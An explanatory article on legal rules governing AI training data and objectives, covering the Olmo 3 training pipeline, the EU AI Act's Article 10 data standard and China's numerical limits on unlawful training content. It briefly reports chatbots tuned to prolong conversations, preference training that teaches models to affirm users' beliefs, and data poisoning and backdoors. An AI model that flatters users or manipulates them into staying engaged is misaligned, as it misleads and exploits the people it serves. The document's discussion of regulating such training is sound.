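# Legal rules on AI training data and training objectives

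## How AI systems are trained and where a rule can apply

Legal rules on AI training apply while a developer is still building an AI system. Most of them concern training data, the text, images and records from which a system learns. They limit what data a developer may use, or specify how the developer must obtain, check or disclose it. A smaller number concern the training objective, the quantity that training raises or lowers. The European Union, China and some US states have rules on training in force. Most product law covers finished products, which a regulator can buy and test, but to apply a rule on training, the regulator has to find out what happened inside a company, often months earlier.

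Training data drew lawmakers' attention partly because the technology changed. In the 2010s, engineers improved AI mainly by designing better models, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). Since about 2020, they have applied fairly standard methods to enormous amounts of data, and the resulting models acquire their abilities from the data rather than having engineers build in each one.

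### From raw text to a finished model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn text into a probability for each possible next word. The weights start random, and training adjusts them. Companies that sell models seldom publish the whole training process, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) points out. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has published the full process for its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for every stage. The larger model has 32 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards, but its training follows the usual steps.

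The developer starts by collecting text. The Olmo team took 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Simple filters removed spam, adult sites, repetitive pages and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates cut that to 9.7 billion. The team then sorted the rest by topic and by an automatic quality score, and trained many tiny models on different mixtures to see which proportions worked best. In one example, it discarded the worst 40 per cent of the documents and repeated the best 5 per cent seven times. Web pages made up about three quarters of the final mix of 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and scientific papers and computer code made up most of the rest. A list of sources alone would show little of how the team filtered and weighted the text.

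Next comes pre-training, in which the model reads the mix and tries to predict each token from the ones before it. The training program measures its error with a loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1};\, \theta)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, u_i for the token at position i, and P for the probability the model gives that token after seeing the previous k tokens. A position adds about 0.69 to the loss if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one chance in a hundred. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the total, and repeats this for weeks. The formula has no term for truth or decency, so a lower loss means only that the model better imitates whatever text the developer supplied.

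Pre-training and two shorter stages of the same kind produce a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. For Olmo, these stages used over 90 per cent of the computing power. Fine-tuning then trains the base model further on a smaller, selected dataset. Olmo's contained about 2.25 million prompts with worked answers, many of them written by other AI models. Fine-tuning usually keeps the same prediction loss and changes only the text. Many developers then add preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one.

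Reinforcement learning works differently. The model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives the objective in its simplest form:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\,q \sim D,\; o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\,[\,r(o)\,]$$

The model π_θ is given a prompt q from a dataset D and produces an output o, which receives a score r(o), called the reward. E means the average over many prompts and outputs. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model is right 30 per cent of the time, the expected reward is 0.3. Training is meant to raise this number.

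The reward can come from several sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The Olmo team used about 105,000 prompts and scored most answers with programs. One program compared mathematical answers with known solutions, and another ran computer code against tests. Open-ended chat has no known solution, so another language model scored each answer between 0 and 1. Finding out what Olmo was trained to aim for in conversation would require examining that model and its instructions.

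The whole run for the 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips and cost about $2.75 million at rental prices. The base model took up all but about nine of those days.

### Four places for a rule

The expected-reward formula shows where the law can intervene. A design rule limits the purpose, architecture or computing power of what a developer may build, whatever the data. It governs the make-up of π_θ, and the developer has to satisfy it before training starts. A data rule governs D and the text used in the earlier stages. An objective rule governs r, or requires the developer to state what r was. A behaviour rule governs o, the output of the finished system, however the system was trained. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which is about giving the public a say in AI, makes much the same division, treating data, architecture, objectives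 and runtime behaviour as separate points of decision.

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that plays the part of a friend. It notices that lonely users are its most loyal customers, and it sets out to keep them talking. (Some US states now have laws on companion chatbots of this type.)

A design rule might forbid companion products for children, or a companion that permanently stores what each user confides. No model exists to test at the design stage, so an inspector would need the plans, meaning the product specification, the intended users and the structure of the system.

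Under a data rule, the company might need consent before it trained on private conversations. The inspector would want the dataset, the records of how the company collected it, and the filters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a real dataset from Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. It held 50 million partial conversations, each labelled with how many more messages the user sent and whether the user asked for a different reply. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) lists such logged behaviour as a separate type of training data. An inspector would need to read the labels as well as the conversations to see what the company was using the conversations for.

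A rule on training objectives might forbid training a chatbot to prolong conversations. To check compliance, an inspector has to read the code that computes the reward, and sometimes that is enough. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used conversation length as one of its rewards. The nth message in a conversation of N turns received a reward of γ^(N−n)·N, where γ is a discount factor, so longer conversations received more reward and the messages near the end received the most.

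In the Chai case, the team trained a separate reward model to predict whether a user would write back. The chatbot drafted several replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score. In live tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations grew by up to 70 per cent and user retention rose by more than 30 per cent. The engagement score never altered the chatbot's weights, which came from ordinary fine-tuning on novels and other literature. Whether a law against "training a chatbot to maximise engagement" would cover this depends on whether "chatbot" includes the reward model that scores the replies.

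The company could also get round such a law by dropping the reward and fine-tuning only on the conversations that ran longest. The formal objective would then be prediction error, but the selection of data would have the same effect as the reward had before. This result can also occur without anyone intending it. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for users' well-being, argues that when preference labels reward affirmation, a model learns to endorse what users believe as well as to comfort them. In that case, the reward code would refer only to "the answer people preferred", and the inspector would have to look for a pattern in the labels.

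A behaviour rule might require a chatbot to say that it is a machine, or to let a user leave without pleading with them to stay. An inspector can check conduct that is visible in a single conversation using test accounts and logs, without training records. But a slight tendency to prolong conversations may show only in averages over thousands of users. Chai could measure this tendency because it could run the same chatbot with and without the reward model, which an outside tester usually cannot do.

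One statute can contain several of these rules. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models (the companies that develop them and place them on the market) to publish a summary of their training content, which is a data rule. The Act adds duties for models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold based on a feature of the design. It also requires that people be told when they are talking to an AI assistant, which is a behaviour rule.

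### What form the rule takes

A rule on training can be a ban, a quality standard, a duty to disclose or a duty to follow a process. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter from the US National Academies, classifies rules in a related way, by whether they require a means or an end and whether they address one component of a problem or the whole problem.

A ban on rewarding session length forbids one specific training method. The rule is clear to the company and easy to state in court, but the regulator has to find a violation that the company has a strong incentive to hide. A quality standard, such as a ceiling on the share of unlawful documents in a dataset, requires a result and lets the company choose the method. The Regulatory Review's *A System for Effective Rule Design* compares this type of rule to a limit on factory emissions and cites a warning from the legal scholar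 Cary Coglianese that, unless the regulator can monitor compliance, firms may meet the limit on paper while evading its purpose. Monitoring training data means drawing samples from billions of documents on the company's own machines.

A disclosure rule requires the provider to describe how it trains a system but does not restrict the training. A regulator can check within minutes that the description exists, but needs access to the training data to check that it is true.

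The duty to follow a process goes back to *Management-Based Regulation*, which used its title as the name for laws that require firms to do their own planning and write their own internal rules, without prescribing a technology or a result. Before training, the chatbot company would have to assess whether its reward could make users dependent, and record its decision. This duty suits a regulator who knows less than the firm, but the firm could complete every step and still train the same chatbot. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) counts licences among the traditional methods of regulation, and a licence can back any of these duties by making permission depend on meeting them.

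Lawmakers also have to choose how specific a rule's wording should be. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give the example of a very specific rule requiring developers to fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Such a rule might become outdated, they show, because developers had relied on that method to make models refuse harmful requests, but newer research suggested that intervening on a model's internal representations could work better. For most requirements on the most advanced models, they prefer broad principles at first, with close oversight, and more detailed rules later.

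### Reasons for and against acting at the training stage

Some wrongs are complete once the data has been copied. If a developer copies a private medical file or a pirated book, the person concerned may have a grievance even if the model never repeats a line of it, and a rule on the model's behaviour would not cover that wrong. Ettinger and colleagues give a bank statement as a clear example of a document no language model should train on, and their filter for personal information removed 4.9 per cent of the academic and other PDF files that reached it. But such a filter works on files the developer has already downloaded, so a rule against the copying itself would have to apply earlier, at collection.

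Another reason is that some abilities are hard to remove after training. A developer can fine-tune a model to refuse questions about making a pathogen, but the knowledge may remain in the weights, and a clever prompt or further training may draw it out. Leaving the material out of the training data would avoid this problem, if it works.

After release, a company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can still patch or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, anyone may hold a copy, and later orders to the company will not affect those copies. Training is the last stage at which a rule could affect all of them. Some researchers add that certain advanced agents could not be tested safely even if a regulator had access to them.

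However, regulators mostly cannot see the training process. Schuett and colleagues doubt that even technical standards bodies have the expertise, or the access to training data, to work out what is wrong with a dataset. The law may also apply late. Gstrein and colleagues explain that the AI Act applies when someone places a system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, and that it excludes systems made purely for research. An inspector may therefore arrive after training is over and have to rely on whatever records the provider kept.

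The link between data and behaviour is also uncertain, and this seems the more serious difficulty because full access would not resolve it. The Olmo team tried two ways of training an early version of its smaller model on the same answers from a stronger model. Training it to imitate the answers lowered its average test score from 70.3 to 64.5. Training it instead to prefer them to worse answers from a weak model raised the score to 72.9. An inspector who saw only the stronger model's answers could not have predicted whether the score would rise or fall.

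Training aims that look harmless can also have bad effects. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth made wrong answers more likely, and that the effect was larger when users had stated a belief of their own. Automatic filters for toxic text can suppress legitimate writing in African American English, as van Duijn and colleagues note. For reasons like these, Schuett and colleagues warn that overly specific data rules could be ineffective or even harmful.

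Finally, later training can change a model's behavior. On the Olmo team's safety tests, the 32-billion-weight model scored 64.8 after fine-tuning and 68.8 after reinforcement learning. The team then extended the reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300, using the same set of prompts, and the score improved to 83.6. An approval based on the earlier model would not have described the new one. Someone who downloads published weights can also lower the score with further training. The problem is permanent for agents that keep learning in use. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that much of the data that shapes them may arrive after deployment, while the AI Act's data requirements for high-risk systems apply largely beforehand.

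## The EU's data quality standard for high-risk AI systems

Article 10 of the AI Act sets the data requirements for high-risk systems. Some high-risk systems are stand-alone systems with a sensitive use, such as hiring, credit scoring, exam marking or policing. Others are built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts. In July 2026 the EU postponed the application of Article 10 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

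### What the article requires

Paragraph 1 covers validation data and testing data as well as training data. The developer uses validation data to adjust settings and choose between versions, and keeps testing data aside to measure how well the finished system works. All three must meet the criteria in paragraphs 2 to 4. For systems that do not learn from data, such as a program that follows handwritten rules, paragraph 6 applies the criteria only to the testing data.

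Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and marks each applicant as suitable or unsuitable for interview. Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 10*, the consolidated text, requires data governance practices appropriate to that purpose and lists eight subjects for them. The company has to address its design choices and the origin of the data, including the purpose for which any personal data was first collected. For CVs sent to an employer, that purpose was hiring, not training software. The company also has to address labelling and cleaning, so it should know who decided which past applicants counted as "suitable". It has to assess whether it has enough suitable data, and identify gaps and ways to fill them.

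It also has to state its assumptions about what the data measure. This may be the most useful item on the list. The label "suitable", for example, probably records whom a manager chose to hire rather than who would have done the job well.

The last two subjects concern bias. The company must examine its datasets for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The text emphasizes feedback loops. For example, if employers interview only the people the software recommends, next year's training data will contain results for those people alone, and retraining won't correct the software's mistakes about the others.

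Under the quality standard in paragraph 3, datasets must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, and free of errors and gaps "to the best extent possible". They must also have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. A provider may meet the standard with several datasets taken together. Paragraph 4 adds that the data must reflect the place and setting of use. For example, hiring software trained on job applications to London banks may wrongly assess the qualifications of nurses in Lisbon.

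Paragraph 2 of Article 10 requires providers to follow a process, while paragraphs 3 and 4 set a quality standard. None of them sets a numerical threshold. These rules suit a company that assembled its own dataset, but many providers now build on another developer's language model and cannot inspect the trillions of tokens it was trained on. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, but it is unclear how far Article 10 applies to the developer's pre-training data.

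### How the wording softened

The Commission's 2021 proposal required datasets to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, with no qualification. Under a literal reading, a company with a dataset of 200,000 old applications would have broken the law if one of them contained a wrong date.

In December 2022, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added "to the best extent possible" before the words on errors and completeness. It said it had adjusted the requirements to make them more technically feasible and less burdensome. The European Parliament's version of June 2023, quoted in the law firm Baker Botts' *Preparing for the EU AI Act Data Governance*, introduced "sufficiently representative". The final law includes both phrases. Developers often protect the privacy of people in a dataset by deleting details or adding random noise, which makes the data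 less complete or less accurate. The Act's preamble states that the requirement should not affect such techniques.

Under the 2021 wording, an authority would only have had to find an error. Now it has to show that the provider could reasonably have done better, which means arguing about cost and technique. The plain-language summary that the European Commission prints above the article still describes the data as "free of errors", but it has no legal force.

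### Small groups in the hiring example

"Sufficiently representative" is hardest to apply when a group is small. Suppose the hiring company tests its software on 5,000 applicants, and 2 per cent of them, 100 people, belong to one ethnic minority. A panel of recruiters has assessed every applicant, and the company counts an error whenever the software disagrees with the panel. The software is wrong about 10 of the 100 minority applicants and 490 of the other 4,900, so the observed error rate is 10 per cent for both. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is:

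$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here p is the observed error rate and n is the number of people. The margin is about 0.8 percentage points for the 4,900 applicants and about 5.9 for the 100 minority applicants, whose true error rate could plausibly be anywhere between 4 and 16 per cent. The company would report equal error rates, although its data would also be consistent with the software making mistakes about minority applicants 50 per cent more often than about everyone else.

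This test set is representative in the everyday sense because the minority makes up the same share of it as of all applicants. To reduce the minority's margin to one point, the company would need about 3,460 minority applicants, which would mean testing about 173,000 people if it kept sampling in proportion. Recruiting extra minority applicants for a second test set would cost far less, and paragraph 3 permits this because it allows datasets to be combined. About 860 minority applicants would give a margin of two points. Smaller subgroups would require still more people. If half of the 100 minority applicants are women, the margin for those women alone is over eight points.

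Article 10 does not set an acceptable margin. A company could argue that 100 people are enough because they match the population, and an authority could answer that 100 people are too few to reveal the discrimination that paragraph 2 requires the company to look for. The authority seems to have the better argument, because paragraph 3 requires the data to have appropriate statistical properties for groups as well as overall.

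### Permission to use sensitive data

The company can do this calculation only if it knows which applicants belong to the minority. EU data protection law generally forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act makes an exception for work on bias. This exception was originally in Article 10(5) and covered only providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, deleted that paragraph and put a wider permission in a new Article 4a.

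A provider of a high-risk system may process such data only as far as is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and six conditions apply together:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
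- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not have been enough.

Article 4a now gives the same permission to deployers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that use them, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. Lawmakers reasoned that deployers can cause bias too and that bias also occurs outside the high-risk categories, giving the example of tools that score applications for public permits and licences. These additional providers and deployers may use the permission only for the serious kinds of bias that Article 10 lists, and they must still meet the strict necessity test and all six conditions. Article 4a lets the developer of an ordinary chatbot,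 for example, check whether the chatbot treats ethnic groups differently, but it does not oblige any of these providers or deployers to look for bias.

The move also made the permission apply sooner. If it had stayed in Article 10, the EU would have postponed it with the rest. As a separate article, it has applied since the amending regulation entered into force, which was on 27 July 2026 according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. The hiring company can therefore test for bias well before it has to.

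Davenport (2025) convenes the working group that drafts the technical standards for Article 10. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, he explained that the group was leaving out the permission to use sensitive data where "strictly necessary" to correct bias, because it was not a requirement and there was little earlier practice to build on. He asked how anyone would standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary", and invited help. Under the deletion rule, a company must delete ethnicity labels once it has corrected a bias, so an authority that arrives a year later cannot repeat the calculation and has to rely on the company's own report.

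### Whether more representative data makes errors more equal

Article 10 is based on the assumption that better datasets produce fairer systems, which research only partly supports. For *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained systems to read chest X-rays on data with different proportions of men and women. Systems trained on few patients of one sex did worse on that sex. Even when the smaller group made up a quarter of the training data, results for that group were significantly worse than with equal numbers.

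Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, worked out when more data helps. They split the difference in error between two groups, 0 and 1, into three parts:

$$\text{gap} = \left|\,(B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1) + (N_0 - N_1)\,\right|$$

B is error that arises because the type of model fits a group poorly. V is error from training on a limited sample, and N is error that no model could avoid with the information available. Adding examples from the smaller group reduces its V but not its N. If CVs contain little useful information about people who learned their trade informally, another thousand such CVs will not help much, and the company would do better to add a skills test.

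Training data that matches the makeup of the population does not always give the most equal error rates across groups. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues found less racial bias in face recognition models trained on African faces alone than in models trained on a balanced set.

Some bias has nothing to do with who is in the dataset. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs and treated them as a measure of need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the software underestimated how ill Black patients were. Removing the disparity would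 have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. More representative data would not have fixed this, because the developer had chosen the wrong quantity to predict. Article 10's duty to set out assumptions about what the data measure comes closest to catching such a mistake. On this evidence, that duty may matter more than the requirement that data be "sufficiently representative", which has received more attention.

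### Who checks the data

The hiring company will check its own compliance. According to VDE, a German technical association, providers of stand-alone high-risk systems generally assess themselves, except in biometrics, such as face recognition. Providers of biometric systems can also assess themselves if they have applied the relevant European standards. Otherwise, they need an outside assessor, called a notified body. Systems built into products follow the procedure in the law for that product, which for many medical devices requires a notified body. The European Parliament and Council clarified in 2026 that including high-risk AI in a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body.

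The provider must draw up the technical file set out in the European Commission's *Annex IV*. The file must describe where the datasets came from, how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them, how accurate the system is for specific groups, and what the provider designed the system to optimise for. The hiring company would have to give an error rate for minority applicants. Annex IV does not expressly require a margin of error, and without one a reader could think the 10 per cent figure is more precise than it is.

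National market surveillance authorities supervise most systems and have strong formal rights to data. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, providers must give them full access to the training, validation and testing datasets, remotely where appropriate, as far as the authorities need it for their tasks. Authorities can get source code only if they give reasons, need the code to assess compliance, and have either exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documents or found them insufficient. Inspectors can therefore see the code that computes a reward, which would reveal the training objective, only as a last resort. National equality bodies can obtain documentation through the surveillance authority when they need it for their work.

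If a company builds a hiring system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office supervises the system instead. The 2026 amendment lets the office enter business premises in the EU, copy data, question staff and order a company to keep records. The office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

A provider that breaches Article 10 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for giving an authority incorrect or misleading answers is €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover, again whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the amendment extended this rule to somewhat larger companies. No authority has fined anyone under Article 10 because it does not yet apply.

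Many systems will also be exempt from it for some time. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. The hiring company could release its software in November 2027 and go on selling it without meeting Article 10. Lawyers will probably disagree about whether retraining the same software on new CVs counts as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

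### Standards still in draft

The Act leaves the technical detail to European standards, which companies can choose to follow. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each published standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the law. Lawmakers gave the lack of finished standards as one of their main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules, and also cited the delay in setting up national authorities.

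Two draft standards matter for Article 10. The dataset standard, prEN 18284, defines metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards institute. The bias standard, prEN 18283, covers bias in datasets and bias from the design of the algorithm, but only where the provider or deployer did not intend it. The hiring company most needs the bias draft's section on how to measure bias, which had the note "help welcomed" beside it in the June 2025 outline that Davenport presented.

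ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that experts went through both drafts at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026 and aimed to send them to the Commission by 15 June, before a public enquiry. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, still listed both as under development.

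To speed up their work, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 to skip the final formal vote on a draft if its public enquiry went well, and to deal with any comments in the next version. The dataset and bias standards are among the drafts affected. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measure as exceptional and temporary. Critics cited by the law firm CMS fear that smaller drafting groups and fewer steps will weaken consensus. An enquiry can still stop a draft, as happened with the related standard on quality management, which failed its vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. It was published by July.

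Some of the doubts are about who should decide such things. The article *Standardised bias?* questions, on grounds of feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights, whether standards bodies can settle matters of bias. It is hardly an engineering question how large a gap in errors between ethnic groups is tolerable. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman asked the Commission to ensure more transparency in the development of the AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

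### Is the standard too vague, or too demanding?

Critics complain that the standard is both too demanding and too vague. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems in general, and that the 2026 amendment was largely cosmetic and gave more time without fixing the problem. The charge that nobody could comply with Article 10 was fair against the 2021 text but is much weaker against the final one, which requires what is possible, judged by the system's purpose. But lawmakers made the standard attainable by adding words such as "sufficiently", which leave companies unsure whether they have complied.

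Defenders of the standard can reply that no single numerical threshold would suit both a system that reads X-rays and one that filters CVs. Schuett and colleagues' argument for starting with broad principles supports this reply. Courts also routinely apply open terms such as "reasonable care".

That reply is less convincing because the provider usually makes the first judgement. In hiring, the provider decides what is sufficient, and an authority may never check. A standard could narrow this discretion without setting an error rate for every industry, for instance by requiring providers to report the number of people tested and the margin of error for each group. If the standards bodies are late again, the Act allows the Commission to write its own common specifications, and providers that follow them would get the same presumption of compliance.

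## China's numerical limits on unlawful content in training data

Chinese standards set numerical limits on unlawful content in training data, unlike the EU's Article 10. Under these standards, a developer should not train on a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is unlawful or "unhealthy", and should test samples of the whole dataset against fixed pass rates. The restricted content ranges from stolen trade secrets to material that harms the country's image.

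### The duties behind the numbers

The numerical limits implement the Interim Measures for generative AI services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*), which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Measures apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, but not to a laboratory that develops a model without offering it to the public there.

Article 7 requires providers to use data and foundation models (large models on which others build) from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. They must also take "effective measures" to improve the quality of the data and make it more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Article 8 covers labelling, in which people or programs attach categories or ratings to examples. Providers must write clear labelling rules, train the labellers and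 check samples of their work.

"Effective measures" is about as vague as the EU's "sufficiently representative", but China added figures within seven months. In February 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued the technical document TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Two national standards followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. GB/T 45654, translated as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), covers the whole service. GB/T 45652, the same agency's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), covers only the data for pre-training and fine-tuning. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the services standard, which may be one reason its thresholds look attainable.

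### How a provider checks its data

The services standard defines a source as a web domain, a data supplier, an open dataset or something similar. Before collecting data from a source, a provider examines a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or unhealthy, it must not collect from that source. After collection, the provider repeats the check on the data and must not train on any source that fails.

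None of the three documents sets a sample size for this check. If a provider checked only 20 pages, a website with unlawful content on 10 per cent of its pages would pass about 39 per cent of the time. Because the definition of a source is broad, a website with unlawful content on half its pages, which would fail by itself, could still pass as 1 per cent of a large open dataset.

Next, the provider filters all the data, using keywords, human spot checks or classifiers (models that sort content into categories). It then tests the result in two ways:

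- People examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 per cent must pass.
- Software examines at least 10 per cent of the data, and at least 98 per cent must pass.

The services standard applies both tests separately to text, images, audio and video. Under TC260-003 and the data standard, the samples come from the training data as a whole.

The software test is probably less strict than its higher threshold makes it look. A provider can use the same classifier to filter the data and then to test it, and the classifier will miss the same items both times. If it detected only half the unlawful items in a dataset, the provider would report 2 per cent unlawful content when the true figure was 4 per cent.

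A provider that uses foreign data, which includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, must combine it with domestic data in a "reasonable" proportion, but the standards give no ratio. The data standard also requires each source to supply at least 1 per cent of the data of its type. Read literally, that allows no more than 100 sources of Chinese text, while a web crawl may cover millions of domains. TC260-003 prohibited training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules, but neither of the 2025 standards repeats that prohibition.

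### What counts as unlawful

The services standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The 5 per cent limit covers the 29 risks in the first four.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
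| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, physical or mental health |
| Failing in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful medical information |

Political content therefore appears in the same group as terrorism and pornography. The standard does not define what harms the national image, so a grader could plausibly fail an accurate news report about official corruption. It recommends a keyword list of at least 10,000 terms, with at least 200 for each risk in the "core values" group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Providers should update the list weekly.

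Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated all three rules. For the data standard, it translated only the draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024). CSET wrote in its introduction that "safety" in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule, as well as protecting people from physical harm and disinformation.

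### What a sample of 4,000 can show

A dataset passes the human check if no more than 160 of the 4,000 items fail. If p is the true share of unlawful items and the sample is random, the chance of passing is:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{160} \binom{4000}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{4000-k}$$

Here k is the number of unlawful items in the sample. A dataset with 3 per cent unlawful items almost always passes. The chance of passing falls to about 52 per cent when 4 per cent of items are unlawful, about 7 per cent when 4.5 per cent are, and about 0.2 per cent when 5 per cent are.

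The test's precision depends almost entirely on the size of the sample, so it is about the same for a dataset of ten million items as for one of ten billion. At one minute per item, a person could read a sample of 4,000 short texts in only about 67 hours.

The sample is almost useless for finding rare items. Suppose one item in a million contains dangerous instructions. The chance that the sample includes any of them is:

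$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{4000} \approx 0.004$$

That is about 0.4 per cent. Even if a grader found one, the dataset could still pass, because the test allows 159 other failures. Graders would have to read about three million items to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Data containing rare dangerous documents could also pass the check on the larger software sample. If one document in a million were dangerous, Olmo's 9.7 billion web documents would include 9,700 dangerous ones, and a 10 per cent sample would contain about 970. That sample could include 19.4 million failures and still meet the 98 per cent threshold. To remove rare dangerous material, a developer has to search every document for it.

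Deliberate poisoning raises the same difficulty, because an attacker may plant only a few documents to make a model misbehave. The data standard recommends but does not require checks for poisoned data. The services standard requires providers to test the model regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by particular inputs.

The number of violations a test allows matters as much as the sample size. For personal information, the services standard again calls for a sample of 4,000, but every item containing such information must have consent or another legal ground. A dataset in which one item in a thousand broke this rule would pass only about 1.8 per cent of the time. This test is far stricter than the one for unlawful content, although it would still miss a violation occurring once in a million items.

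These figures hold only if the sample is honestly random and the graders agree. The provider may draw and grade the sample itself. The standards do not define an "item", so one unlawful paragraph might fail an entire book or only one of a thousand extracts from it. The graders' strictness also matters a lot near the threshold. If one team would mark 4 per cent of a dataset as unlawful and a stricter team 5 per cent, the dataset has about an even chance of passing with the first team and almost none with the second. A disagreement of that size seems quite possible for a category like harm to the national image.

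### Filing before launch

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. This covers most public chatbots. The article does not specify whether these steps must come before launch, but in practice companies complete the filing first.

TC260-003 makes the data tests part of this procedure. A provider assesses itself or hires an outside assessor, records a result for every requirement, and submits the report when it files. The company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts must sign a self-assessment. A provider that misses a requirement must explain why and either show that another measure works equally well or describe how it will comply later. The report then concludes that the provider "partially" meets the requirements, so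 on paper, at least, a failed data test need not end the application.

The 2025 standards also have less legal force than their wording suggests. A commercial catalogue lists the data standard, *GB/T 45652-2025*, as recommended rather than mandatory. The services standard includes the 5 per cent limit in its main text but puts the 4,000-item test in an annex marked "for reference". However, its introduction says the standard supports filing, so a company that wants approval has good reason to follow it.

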